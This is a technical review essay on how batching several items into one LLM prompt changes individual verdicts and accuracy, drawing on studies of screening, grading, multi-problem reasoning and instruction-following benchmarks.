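In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had two models screen 6,642 papers from five reviews, once one at a time and once in batches of 20. Depending on the review, batching changed 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's individual decisions and 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

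A summary score can describe such changes badly, as one of the reviews shows. Hida and colleagues used the F2 score, which rewards finding relevant papers more than it penalizes letting in irrelevant ones. Batching raised Llama's score on this review from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 decisions went from right to wrong and only 29 went from wrong to right. The 29 were all relevant papers that the model had missed before. Of the 85, 13 were relevant papers that it now missed and 72 were irrelevant papers that it now let in.

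In the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of the papers were relevant, Llama accepted more papers in batches than one at a time. In the fifth review, where 53% were relevant, its acceptance rate fell by 25 percentage points in batches. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may pull the share of accepted papers in each batch toward a middling value, but a single balanced review is weak evidence for that.

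Some of these flips may be noise, since Hida and colleagues did not repeat their calls. When they added one sentence to the single-item prompt about how common relevant papers were, up to 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions and up to 2.3% of Llama's changed. Batching changed considerably more decisions, especially for Llama.

### Separability

Xie and Alanwar measured such baselines systematically and then traced where the flips come from. They call a model's verdicts separable if the verdict on an item depends on that item alone. An item's context in a batch has three parts: its position $s$, its batch membership $N$ (the set of other items in the prompt) and the order $\omega$ in which those other items appear. If $Y_i$ is the verdict on item $i$, separability requires

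$$Y_i(s, N, \omega) = Y_i(s', N', \omega')$$

for every item and every pair of contexts. People who batch their items usually take this for granted, but nothing in a language model guarantees it. By the time the model writes its twelfth verdict, it has processed the other 24 texts and written eleven verdicts of its own.

Xie and Alanwar tested five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three tasks of 2,000 items each. The models rated the harm in social-media comments on a five-level scale, graded short answers to science questions, and estimated the star ratings of reviews. Xie and Alanwar converted each verdict into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a comment reaches the level of a personal insult. For each task, the models judged every item alone and then in three random splits of the 2,000 items into 80 batches of 25.

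Qwen3-4B graded one student's answer as correct when the answer was alone in the prompt, as partially correct in two random batches, and as correct in a third. It gave its chosen grade a probability of at least 85% every time.

Over all items, a new random partition changed this share of decisions:

| Model | Harm | Baseline | Grading | Baseline | Stars | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 4.6 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
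| Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 6.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 10.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Granite | 15.7 | 5.9 | 21.7 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| GLM-4 | 16.2 | 6.5 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

*Decisions changed, in percent, from Xie and Alanwar. The baseline is the largest effect of a trivial change, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction.*

On the harm and grading tasks, 11% to 22% of decisions changed. Numerical noise in the computation accounts for little of this, since it changed only 0.5% to 2.1% of decisions. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on the same tasks. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, because Qwen3-32B changed 14.6% of its decisions on the harm task, nearly as many as Qwen3-8B.

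The star ratings also changed, for 16% to 21% of reviews, but most changes were between adjacent ratings on the same side of the threshold, such as from four stars to five. Only 2.9% to 3.9% of the decisions changed. Most reviews are clearly good or bad, so few are close to the threshold.

Ordinary validation would have missed nearly all of this. Xie and Alanwar compared the verdicts with human labels by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen harmful comment above a randomly chosen harmless one (ties count half). For the five smaller models, batching changed AUROC on harm and grading by between −0.033 and +0.010. Gemma-4's AUROC on harm rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.835, while the share of comments it flagged fell from 49% to 31%, or by about 360 of the 2,000 comments. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the comments, so a general shift toward leniency doesn't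 change it.

### Order, position and company

A new random partition changes all three parts of an item's context at once. To separate them, Xie and Alanwar also rearranged the batches in more limited ways:

| Rearrangement | Order of neighbours | Position | Batch membership | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the item in place and reorder the others | changes | same | same | $F_1$ |
| Reorder the whole batch | changes | changes | same | $F_2$ |
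| Keep the item in place and give it new neighbours | changes | same | changes | $F_3$ |
| New random partition | changes | changes | changes | $F_4$ |

New neighbours always arrive in some new order, so no rearrangement changes membership by itself. Its contribution has to come from a subtraction. Reordering the whole batch changes everything except membership, which means that any additional flips under a new partition must be due to membership. The same reasoning gives the contribution of position:

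$$\text{membership} = F_4 - F_2, \qquad \text{position} = F_4 - F_3, \qquad \text{order} = F_1$$

The remainder, $F_2 + F_3 - F_4 - F_1$, is an interaction. The same neighbours can affect an item at position 3 differently from one at position 20.

For Qwen3-4B on grading, the flip rates averaged over the three partitions were about 9.3%, 12.0%, 12.2% and 13.5%. Membership therefore contributed 1.5 percentage points, position 1.3, order 9.3 and the interaction 1.4, which add up to 13.5. Across the five models and two tasks, order accounted for 62% to 80% of the flips, position for 5% to 17%, and membership for at most 14%.

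So the arrangement of the other 24 items explains most of the instability, and an item's own position explains little of it. A position curve can't show this because it averages over those arrangements. A model could have a flat curve and still change one verdict in ten whenever someone shuffles the list.

The first verdict depends less on the order of the other items. Xie and Alanwar held items in place at positions 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25 while they reordered the others. Only 4.0% of decisions changed at position 1, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% at the other four. When the model writes the first verdict, it has already processed all 25 texts but has no earlier verdicts to be consistent with.

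A plain average over the five tested positions makes order look less important than it is, because the first position is a fifth of the positions tested but only one twenty-fifth of a batch. The 9.3% for Qwen3-4B corrects for this, and the plain average is 8.0%. The correction assumes that positions 7, 13 and 19 are typical of the interior. It can be checked against items that happened to land in their old position when the whole batch was reshuffled. Over all five models, 11.0% of the decisions on those items changed, close to the corrected average of 10.8%.

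### Why small shifts flip many decisions

It may seem odd that batching barely moves AUROC and yet changes one decision in seven. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a threshold model. Each item has an underlying score, and the decision is "yes" if the score exceeds a threshold. Part of the variation in scores comes from the items themselves, and a share $D$ of the variance comes from the context. If the threshold lies at the median score, two random contexts give an item different decisions with probability

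$$F = \frac{\arccos(1 - D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

A context that contributes 1% of the variance flips 4.5% of the decisions, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%. The flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the variance share because only items near the threshold can flip. If the context moves scores twice as far, about twice as many items are close enough to the threshold to flip, but the variance it contributes is four times as large.

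The loss in AUROC, by contrast, is roughly proportional to the variance itself. If a model would have an AUROC of 0.80 without influence from context, and context then contributes 10% of the score variance among harmful comments and 10% among harmless ones, AUROC falls to about 0.788. Few people would reject a cheaper procedure over a loss of 0.012.

The threshold model simplifies by assuming that context matters equally for every item. It still did well on patterns that Xie and Alanwar had not used to fit it. For instance, between a quarter and a half of all items on harm and grading received at least one dissenting decision over six batches, and the model's predictions of this share were off by 0.4 points on average.

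Unstable items are hard to identify in advance. Items that a model judged with low confidence when they were presented alone flipped between partitions 14% to 38% of the time, but those it judged with high confidence still flipped 6% to 21% of the time. Small batches help only a little. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from the single-item ones, compared with 12% to 23% with fifty.

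### Neighbours' texts and earlier verdicts

When a model judges an item in a batch, it might compare the item with its neighbours' texts. It might also be influenced by the verdicts it has already written, for example by becoming stricter after a run of lenient ones. In ordinary use, changing the texts also changes the verdicts.

Xie and Alanwar distinguished them by making several edits, including the test mentioned earlier, which swaps in another batch's verdicts. For each task, they placed 200 target items at position 13 and, separately, at position 25, and recorded the probabilities for the target's verdict after each edit. Without any edit, this procedure reproduced 97.8% to 99.5% of the original verdicts on harm and grading.

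| Edit | Target decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts taken from another batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts taken from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both taken from the same other batch | 9–22% |
| The model's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the neighbours get alone | 2–12% |
| Target answered before all other items | 6–22% |

*Ranges over five models and two tasks, from Xie and Alanwar.*

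So both routes matter by similar amounts. The content of the earlier verdicts also matters, since shuffling them changed up to 19% of decisions.

The two effects aren't additive, however. If each route contributed separately, swapping texts and verdicts together should generally change more decisions than swapping either one. In seven of the ten combinations of model and task, it changed fewer. This is probably because a single swap leaves the model with verdicts that don't fit the texts, and the mismatch itself changes some decisions. The single swaps therefore probably overstate how much each route contributes in ordinary use, and they don't show which is stronger. The double swap is closest to what happens when an item moves to a different batch. It changed 9% to 22% of decisions, which is close to the flip rates between real partitions.

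### What a vote leaves

The vote from *BatchPrompt* shuffles a batch but never changes its members. It can average out order and position, along with their interaction with membership, but every round of the vote includes the same 24 neighbours. If $V_N$ is the variance that membership contributes to the average decision and $V_R$ is the variance that reshuffling contributes, an average over $m$ orders has variance

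$$V_N + \frac{V_R}{m}$$

More rounds reduce only the second term.

Xie and Alanwar tested this by grading every batch from two partitions in nine orders. Voting over three orders left 71% to 76% of the flips between the partitions, voting over five left 60% to 69%, and voting over nine left 52% to 60%. For example, GLM-4's flip rate on harm fell from 18.0% to 13.2% with three orders and to 9.7% with nine. Their threshold model implies that even with unlimited orders, the decisions on 4.5% to 8.9% of all items would still depend on the other items in the batch.

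Membership only partly explains this slow progress. Under the same threshold model, nine votes would still leave 42% to 45% of the flips if membership had no effect, because flips shrink with the square root of the variance. A majority vote also ignores how far each score is from the threshold. Averaging the scores would use that information and leave 34% to 37% of the flips in the same hypothetical case.

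These runs also settled a doubt about whether membership matters. Xie and Alanwar had fixed a test for this before the main experiment, and the results passed it. But the test gave the first position too much weight, and the outcome was borderline once the weights were corrected. In the nine-order runs, which measured the effect more precisely, membership accounted for 11% to 22% of the variance due to context, and its share was clearly above zero for all five models on both tasks.

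Another option, for anyone able to do it, is to retrain the model. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) compared five trained models that score up to 20 search results in one prompt, with a threshold on the scores determining which results are kept. The models ranked results almost equally well. But when the researchers reordered the same candidates, the sets that a model kept overlapped by only 66% to 84%, depending on the model.

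Their remedy is to show the model the same candidates in $n$ different orders during training and to penalize it when the scores disagree. For one candidate, the quantity that training minimizes is

$$(s_1 - y)^2 + \lambda \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

where $s_i$ is its score in order $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the mean of these scores, $y$ is the target score and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the first term, a model could satisfy the second by giving every candidate the same score. With $n = 2$, this training made the model's selections more stable in a single pass than averaging an untrained model's scores over ten orders. It reduces the dependence without removing it. When a second model answered questions from the top results, 12.5% of its answers still changed with the order, compared with 14.9% to 16.4% after three other kinds of training that also aim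 at stability.

### Is the verdict given alone the right one?

Batching systematically moves verdicts away from the single-item verdicts used so far as the reference. Xie and Alanwar graded every item in fifteen random batches and took the majority verdict, which averages over which other items were in the batch, their order, and the item's position. If batching only added noise around the single-item verdict, the majority verdict should be close to it. It still differed on 8.4% to 17.8% of the items, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for a single batch.

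For Gemma-4 and Granite on harm, about half of this remaining disagreement came from a general shift in strictness, which disappears if the batched threshold is set to flag as many comments as single-item grading does. In the other cases, most of the disagreement was specific to individual items.

But a batch verdict can differ from the single-item verdict and still be correct. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict across batches matched the human label on more than half of the disputed items, and in one of those combinations it matched on 83%. After Xie and Alanwar equalized strictness, the single-item verdict differed from the majority verdict of thirteen batches on 10.4% of items. The verdict from one more random batch differed from such a majority on 11.0%, so judging an item alone has much the same effect as judging it in another random batch.

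Batching can even improve results. The four larger models ranked harmful comments better in batches, with AUROC higher by 0.011 to 0.057, because they rated many comments at the same level when given them one at a time. In the test by Fagerberg and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% of the relevant abstracts when given one abstract at a time and 98% when given batches of 200.

The main reason to judge items alone is therefore consistency, because a student's grade then doesn't depend on which other students' answers are in the prompt. It still depends on the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction changed 4.6% to 8.3% of the five smaller models' single-item grading decisions.

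Pipal and colleagues argue that the error from batching is smaller than the disagreement between the human coders who labeled the tweets, which was between 6% and 21%. But they are comparing a change in average accuracy with a rate of disagreement on individual items. The human disagreement should be compared with the flip rate, which was about as large, at 11% to 22%, for the smaller models on harm and grading. The flip rate could well be lower for the commercial models that Pipal and colleagues tested, and for easier labels. It probably varies a good deal with the material, since for GPT-5-mini, one of those commercial models, it ranged from 1.3% to 14.0% in the screening study.

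A loss of under 2 points may be acceptable to a researcher who only wants to know what share of tweets favors a policy. It is still worth checking the total, because Gemma-4 flagged far fewer comments in batches. Accuracy is the wrong test when the individual verdict matters, as in moderation or grading.

### Keeping items apart at low cost

The saving that motivates batching is partly available without it. Many providers now store the processed form of a prompt's opening, called a cached prefix, and charge less when later prompts begin with the same text. Let $S$ be the number of tokens in the shared instructions, $L$ the number in an item, $k$ the batch size and $c$ the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. The input cost per item is then

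$$cS + L \ \text{(alone, cached)}, \qquad \frac{S}{k} + L \ \text{(batch, uncached)}, \qquad \frac{cS}{k} + L \ \text{(batch, cached)}$$

Pipal and colleagues used about 2,300 tokens of instructions and examples to obtain four labels at once. Suppose a tweet has 60 tokens and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, which Xie and Alanwar give as the upper limit for Anthropic's models and OpenAI's recent ones. A tweet on its own costs the equivalent of 2,360 tokens without a cache and 290 with one. In a batch of 25, each tweet costs the equivalent of 152 tokens without a cache and about 69 with one. Caching alone saves 88% of the input cost, compared with 94% for batching alone. These figures exclude the output and the one-time cost of storing the instructions and examples in the cache.

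For this to work, all the instructions must come before the item, including the final request, which many prompts put at the end. Providers also cache only prefixes above a minimum length, between 512 and 4,096 tokens depending on the model, so short instructions may not qualify. People who run their own models can reuse prefixes of any length with almost no overhead. They can also restrict the model's attention so that each item and its verdict draw only on the instructions and that item. This makes the verdicts separable even when the items share a prompt, provided that each item keeps the same label and position number wherever it appears.

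## Several problems solved in one response

A worked solution to a competition problem can take thousands of tokens, so a model starting the fifth problem in a prompt already has four long solutions of its own in its context. When a model judges a batch of comments, its earlier verdicts influence later ones, even though each verdict is only a word or two. Earlier solutions add far more text that could influence later ones.

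Each problem in such a prompt has an input position, which is its place in the list, and an output position, which is the place of its solution in the response. Models usually solve the problems in the order listed, so moving the fifth problem to second place changes both positions.

The same difficulty arises when models respond with written passages. Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to describe each topic in a list, permuted the list and compared the descriptions by position. Permuting the list controls for differences between topics. But if the model writes its descriptions in list order, a change in a description could come from the topic's position in the prompt or the description's position in the response. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, cite the study as evidence that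 the order of elements in a prompt can change a model's behavior.

### ZeMPE and the missing position effect

*Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2025) introduced ZeMPE, a set of 53,100 multi-item prompts without worked examples. The items come from 6 classification benchmarks and 12 reasoning benchmarks, which range from tracking coin flips to school arithmetic. Seven of the study's 13 models did the classification tasks, and only two of those seven, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B, did the full set of reasoning tasks. The other six models were used in a small side test.

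The seven models averaged 75.5% when classifying single texts and 72.3% when classifying batches of up to 100. They showed no clear position effect, so Wang and colleagues infer that models can use information equally well at every position in such a batch.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from plots of the cumulative share of errors up to each position. If the error rate rose steadily from 25% at the first position to 31% at the last, the first half of the batch would contain 47.3% of the errors, compared with 50% if position had no effect. A 6-point rise in the error rate would therefore be hard to see in such a plot.

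The position result also covers only the classification batches, where each answer is a short label. On the reasoning problems, both models did about as well with several problems from one benchmark as with single problems, and sometimes better, although accuracy usually fell as the number of problems rose from two to ten. They did worse when the problems came from different benchmarks. In those tests, accuracy was below the single-item baseline in 82% of 540 comparisons, by 13.5 points on average, and above it by 2.9 points in the rest. The average loss across all the comparisons was about 10.5 points, but without a breakdown by position, the loss could come from late problems or from mixing benchmarks.

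### Listing the texts in a class

In the same experiments, accuracy also depended on the form of the answer. A model that labels a batch of texts well does much worse when it has to list the numbers of the texts in each class. Given ten reviews, for example, it would have to write that 1, 4, 5 and 9 are positive and the others negative, instead of labeling each review in turn. Compared with ordinary batch labeling, accuracy was 12.1 points lower when the model listed all the classes in one response and 32.0 points lower when each class had its own prompt. Accuracy dropped even with three or five texts.

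Some of the 32-point drop may be due to the scoring. A text counts as correct only if the model lists it under the right class and under no other. If there are two classes and the model handles a text correctly 85% of the time in each prompt, independently, it gets both right only 72% of the time. Models did often list a text under two classes, or under none, when each class had its own prompt. The scoring can't explain the 12-point drop, because there the model could see which texts it had already listed.

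An earlier version of the study, *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once* (2024), replaced each news text with its correct label and asked for the lists again. Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then nearly perfect. So these models can list numbers and classify texts separately, but they lose accuracy when they have to do both together. A separate paper by the same three researchers, *Exploring Limitations of LLM Capabilities with Multi-Problem Evaluation* (2025), reports that the drop persists with worked examples, with step-by-step reasoning and on a newly made dataset. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

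Listing the answers by class also partly separates a text's position in the prompt from its answer's position in the response, since the answers no longer follow the order of the texts. The drop in accuracy is therefore a warning for anyone who studies position by reordering the answers, because an unfamiliar answer format can itself lower accuracy.

### Several hard problems at once

Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, tested 34 models, most of them reasoning models, on problems from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. For a benchmark of $N$ problems, they built $N$ prompts of $s$ problems each:

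$$p_i = (q_i, q_{i+1}, \ldots, q_{i+s-1})$$

The numbering starts again from 1 after the last problem, so every problem appears exactly once at each of the $s$ positions, and no position gets harder problems than another. But a problem always follows the same neighbours, so the design doesn't average out their influence on it.

School arithmetic caused little trouble. DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.2% of such problems alone and 95.8% in groups of twelve. The results were very different on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students:

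| Model | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 31.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.9 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 48.5 | 41.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.2 | 35.0 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini | 73.3 | 62.5 | 53.9 | 52.5 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.7 | 65.8 | 38.9 | 22.9 | 18.0 |

*Accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, by the number of problems in the prompt, from Pan and colleagues.*

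If a model solved the first problem as well as it would alone and ignored the others, its accuracy with $s$ problems would be its single-problem accuracy divided by $s$. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this baseline is 18.1% with three problems and 10.8% with five, and the model scored below both. The extra problems must therefore have hurt its work on the first one too, or stopped it from giving the answer. With five problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only slightly above its baseline (18.0% against 15.3%), while DeepSeek-R1 scored almost twice its baseline.

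Accuracy was highest for the problems at the start and generally declined towards the end, more so as the number of problems grew. Pan and colleagues attribute the contrast with ZeMPE to the difficulty of the tasks. I would add only that solutions are longer than labels, so we would expect the same contrast if output position caused most of the loss of accuracy.

 Hard problems differ from labels in other ways too, however, so the contrast doesn't settle the matter.

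Some of the errors on later problems are not reasoning errors. DeepSeek-R1 often answered only the first problem and skipped the rest. The scoring method also accounted for a small part of the loss. When Pan and colleagues extracted the answers with a language model instead of a program that searched for a fixed format, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy on AIME 2024 with two to five problems per prompt rose from 16.5% to 18.3%.

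### Do early problems use up the effort?

Pan and colleagues suggest that weaker models use too many reasoning tokens on the first problem and leave too few for the rest. They split responses to AIME problems by hand and counted the reasoning tokens for each problem. DeepSeek-R1 and other models that did well with several problems spent relatively few tokens on the first one, while R1-Distill-Qwen-7B spent a large share of its tokens on it. Putting easy problems first also gave better results than putting hard ones first.

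Reasoning models tend to reason for too long on single problems. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), six models kept reasoning well past the point where their measured accuracy peaked, and finished 5.6 to 13.4 points below that peak. Chance probably inflates these drops, as it does position gaps, because the peak is the highest of many noisy estimates.

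Most of the tests allowed 32,000 tokens per response, or 6,400 per problem for five problems. Raising the limit to 128,000 left average scores on AIME 2024 almost unchanged, going from 16.5% to 16.2% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 52.5% to 52.8% for the 32B version. The higher limit should have helped if the first problem had been using up the available tokens. Smaller models did reach the limit fairly often, but some of them were repeating the same phrase endlessly, which a higher limit doesn't fix.

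A looser version of the explanation is still consistent with this test. A model might stop early because it has learned to write responses of a certain length, or a long first solution might disrupt the later ones. Results from Efficient-R1-7B, which was trained to reason more concisely, provide some support. It solved 66.0% of MATH500 benchmark problems when they were given in groups of nine, compared with 49.4% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, even though it did worse on single problems (88.2% against 93.0%). But R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 76.5% in groups of nine without that training, so brevity can't be the only factor.

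Using fewer reasoning tokens per problem does not in itself reduce accuracy. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 used 2,973 reasoning tokens on a problem alone and 689 per problem in batches of 15, with little effect on accuracy. The whole batch took about 10,300 reasoning tokens, three and a half times as many as one problem alone. This fits the REST results for school arithmetic and suggests that shorter reasoning reduces accuracy mainly on problems that need long reasoning.

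### One budget for a whole exam

Fan and colleagues gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, each with a point value, and told the models that all the problems in an exam shared one budget of reasoning tokens. The models could work on the problems in any order and skip any of them.

To measure effort, the researchers assigned each stretch of reasoning to the problem whose number the model had last mentioned. They recorded the solving order separately from the order in the prompt. If problem $i$ has stretches of length $\tau_s$ that start at places $p_s$ in the reasoning, its place in the solving order depends on the weighted average

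$$c_i = \frac{\sum_s \tau_s \, p_s}{\sum_s \tau_s}$$

A brief early mention therefore counts for little if the model does most of the work on that problem later.

| Problems in the exam | Correlation of input position with effort | Correlation of input position with solving order | Problems seriously attempted | Score compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.68 | 4.0 | +2.6 |
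| 10 | −0.38 | 0.66 | 6.1 | −0.4 |
| 20 | −0.48 | 0.69 | 8.1 | −5.0 |

*Results from Fan and colleagues. The correlations control for difficulty. The attempts are averages for the five open models run locally. The last column, in percentage points, compares the exam with giving each problem alone an equal share of the budget.*

Later problems got less effort, especially in longer exams. In 20-problem exams, DeepSeek-V4 Flash did no reasoning on 69% of the problems. Point values had almost no effect on effort or order.

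A tight token budget makes some of the drop in effort on later problems unavoidable. In a second test, on predicting the output of short programs, the budget was 3,000 tokens for up to 20 problems that typically took about 1,000 each. A model that works through 20 such problems in order will run out of tokens before it reaches most of them, however well it reads the later ones. The drop in effort is therefore weak evidence that a problem's position in the prompt itself matters.

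In ten-problem exams arranged from easy to hard, with random point values, the problems that models attempted overlapped by 76% with the earliest problems and by 59% with those that offered the most points per token, the latter being exactly the overlap expected by chance. The models used about a third of their tokens on problems that the same model had failed to solve when given them one at a time with a much larger budget.

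When told to plan how to divide their effort in 20-problem exams, the five open models seriously attempted 54% of the problems instead of 40%, but they followed the prompt's order almost as closely as before. When the hardest problems came first and were worth the fewest points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still mostly started at the top and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy problems came first. The open models mostly scored about the same in both orders.

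### Asking for the answers in reverse

Fan and colleagues observed the solving order but did not control it. The Qwen3 models departed from the prompt order fairly often, but these departures don't reliably separate the effect of a problem's position in the prompt from the effect of its position in the solving order. A model may leave harder problems until later, and it would then score badly on them for reasons unrelated to position.

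A better design would keep the prompt the same and ask for the solutions in list order in one run and in reverse order in another. Let $A_f(1)$ and $A_f(n)$ be the accuracy on the first and last problems in the list when the model answers in list order, and $A_r(1)$ and $A_r(n)$ the accuracy on the same problems when it answers in reverse. If the effects of the two positions simply add up, the loss from being last instead of first is

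$$\text{input loss} = \frac{[A_f(1) + A_r(1)] - [A_f(n) + A_r(n)]}{2}$$

$$\text{output loss} = \frac{[A_f(1) - A_r(1)] - [A_f(n) - A_r(n)]}{2}$$

Suppose a model scores 80% on the first problem and 60% on the last when it answers in list order, and 61% and 71% on the same two problems when it answers in reverse. Of the 20-point difference in list order, 5 points come from being listed last (the input loss) and 15 from being answered last (the output loss). Answering in reverse also lowers this model's scores by 4 points on average, perhaps because the instruction is unusual. This drop doesn't affect the two loss estimates as long as it is the same for both problems.

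Reversing the order of the answers can't show whether a dip in the middle comes from input or output position, because the third of five problems is solved third in either order. Separating the two requires asking for the answers in many different orders. Five problems give 25 combinations of input and output position, and with five answers per response, collecting 500 answers for each combination would take 2,500 responses. Reasoning models need a further check, since they may work through the problems in list order and then write the final answers in the requested order. The relevant order is the one in which the model solves the problems in its reasoning, and a measure like the weighted average above could track it.

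Neither REST nor the exam study asked for answers in reverse order. Xie and Alanwar ran a closer test, in which the model answered one item before all the others. But they measured changes in verdicts given as short labels, so their result doesn't show whether early answers are more accurate or whether long solutions would be affected in the same way.

Older evidence suggests that output position affects accuracy. *QASem Parsing* (2022) describes models trained to write question-and-answer pairs about a sentence. The pairs a model wrote first were more accurate than those it wrote last. The effect was weaker when the training pairs were ordered by where their answers appeared in the sentence than when they were in permuted orders. But if the order isn't specified, a model may start with its highest-confidence pairs. Asking for a particular order would remove that possibility.

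## Hundreds of instructions for one text

A prompt might include a company's style guide that requires short paragraphs, a friendly tone and the names of six products. Each requirement is an item, and one text has to meet them all. A model usually answers a list of problems in order, but it can meet the last requirement of a style guide in its first sentence. Researchers can still match each failure to one requirement, so they can plot failures against position in the list.

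### Up to 500 required words

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report and each instruction is to include one exact keyword. The number of instructions runs from 10 to 500 in steps of 10, with five runs at each step. The keywords come from annual reports that companies file with the US securities regulator, and a program searches each finished text for them.

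A model could pass this test by copying out the list, so the researchers repeated the request whenever a response was just a list. They also repeated it when the model refused or when a second model judged the response incoherent. They tested 20 models, three of them at two reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations.

| Model | Accuracy, 100 | 250 | 500 | Primacy ratio, 100 | 250 | 500 |
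|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 | 0.17 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| o3 (high effort) | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 1.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 | 0.65 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.4 | 77.2 | 42.9 | 0.51 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0 | 44.5 | 27.2 | 3.37 | 2.89 | 1.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.8 | 18.3 | 10.4 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

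*Share of keywords included, in percent, and primacy ratio, by number of instructions, from Jaroslawicz and colleagues.*

Accuracy declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed nearly perfect up to 150 instructions or more and then dropped. GPT-4.1 lost accuracy steadily. Llama 4 Scout fell to 54% at 50 instructions and levelled off near 7%.

Some of the failures at the highest counts may be due more to the report being too short than to the list. With 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to be a keyword to include them all.

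### Late errors divided by early errors

To measure primacy, Jaroslawicz and colleagues split each list into thirds and divide the error rate in the last third by the error rate in the first:

$$R = \frac{e_{\text{late}}}{e_{\text{early}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the model violates late instructions more often than early ones.

In an invented example with 300 instructions, one model misses 10 of the first 100 and 20 of the last 100, so $R = 0.20/0.10 = 2$. A weaker model misses 85 of the first 100 and 95 of the last 100, so $R = 0.95/0.85 \approx 1.12$. Accuracy drops by 10 percentage points for both. The weaker model's ratio is close to 1 because it fails almost everywhere, yet it follows three times as many early instructions as late ones (15 against 5). An error rate can't exceed 100%, so a model that misses 85% of the early instructions can't have a ratio above 1.18.

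In IFScale, the ratio typically peaked at 150 to 200 instructions. Beyond 300, most ratios moved to between 1.0 and 1.5, which Jaroslawicz and colleagues interpret as a shift from favoring early instructions to failing on early and late ones at similar rates. They conclude that putting important instructions first helps less when a prompt contains a very large number of them.

That advice seems right for the weaker models but not for the strongest one. If the error rate in the middle third lies halfway between the other two, the published figures imply that GPT-4o mini's accuracy gap between the first and last thirds was about 19 points with 100 instructions, 16 with 250 and 6 with 500. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimated gap grew from about 8 points with 250 instructions to about 17 with 500, while the ratio of the two thirds' error rates hardly changed. A user of Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore had more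 to gain from ordering the instructions well at 500 than at 250.

The ratio is unreliable when errors are rare. With 100 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 0.51 without reasoning and 3.33 with it, although its accuracy was almost the same (94.4% and 94.8%). Those ratios come from 28 and 26 errors over five reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.17 comes from eight. Seven of the 23 configurations had ratios below 1 with 100 instructions, but this is weak evidence that they followed late instructions better. With 500 instructions there were plenty of errors, and all 23 ratios were above 1, from 1.04 to 1.78. This is the study's best evidence that models follow early instructions better, even though most of the ratios were lower than at the peak.

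The ratio also leaves out the middle third. A model that followed instructions well at both ends of the list and badly in the middle could have a ratio of 1.

### Omitted and altered words

IFScale divides errors into omissions, where the word is missing, and modifications, where the report contains a variant such as "strategic" instead of "strategy". Someone who only needs the report to cover a topic might accept the variant, but an omission may mean the topic is missing too.

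As lists grew, omissions increasingly outnumbered alterations. GPT-4.1 made 1.9 omissions for every alteration with 100 instructions and 5.4 with 500. Llama 4 Scout made 34.9 with 500. Jaroslawicz and colleagues suggest that reasoning models more often attempt a variant of a word instead of dropping it, but o3, a reasoning model, made 6.3 omissions per alteration with 500 instructions, slightly more than GPT-4.1.

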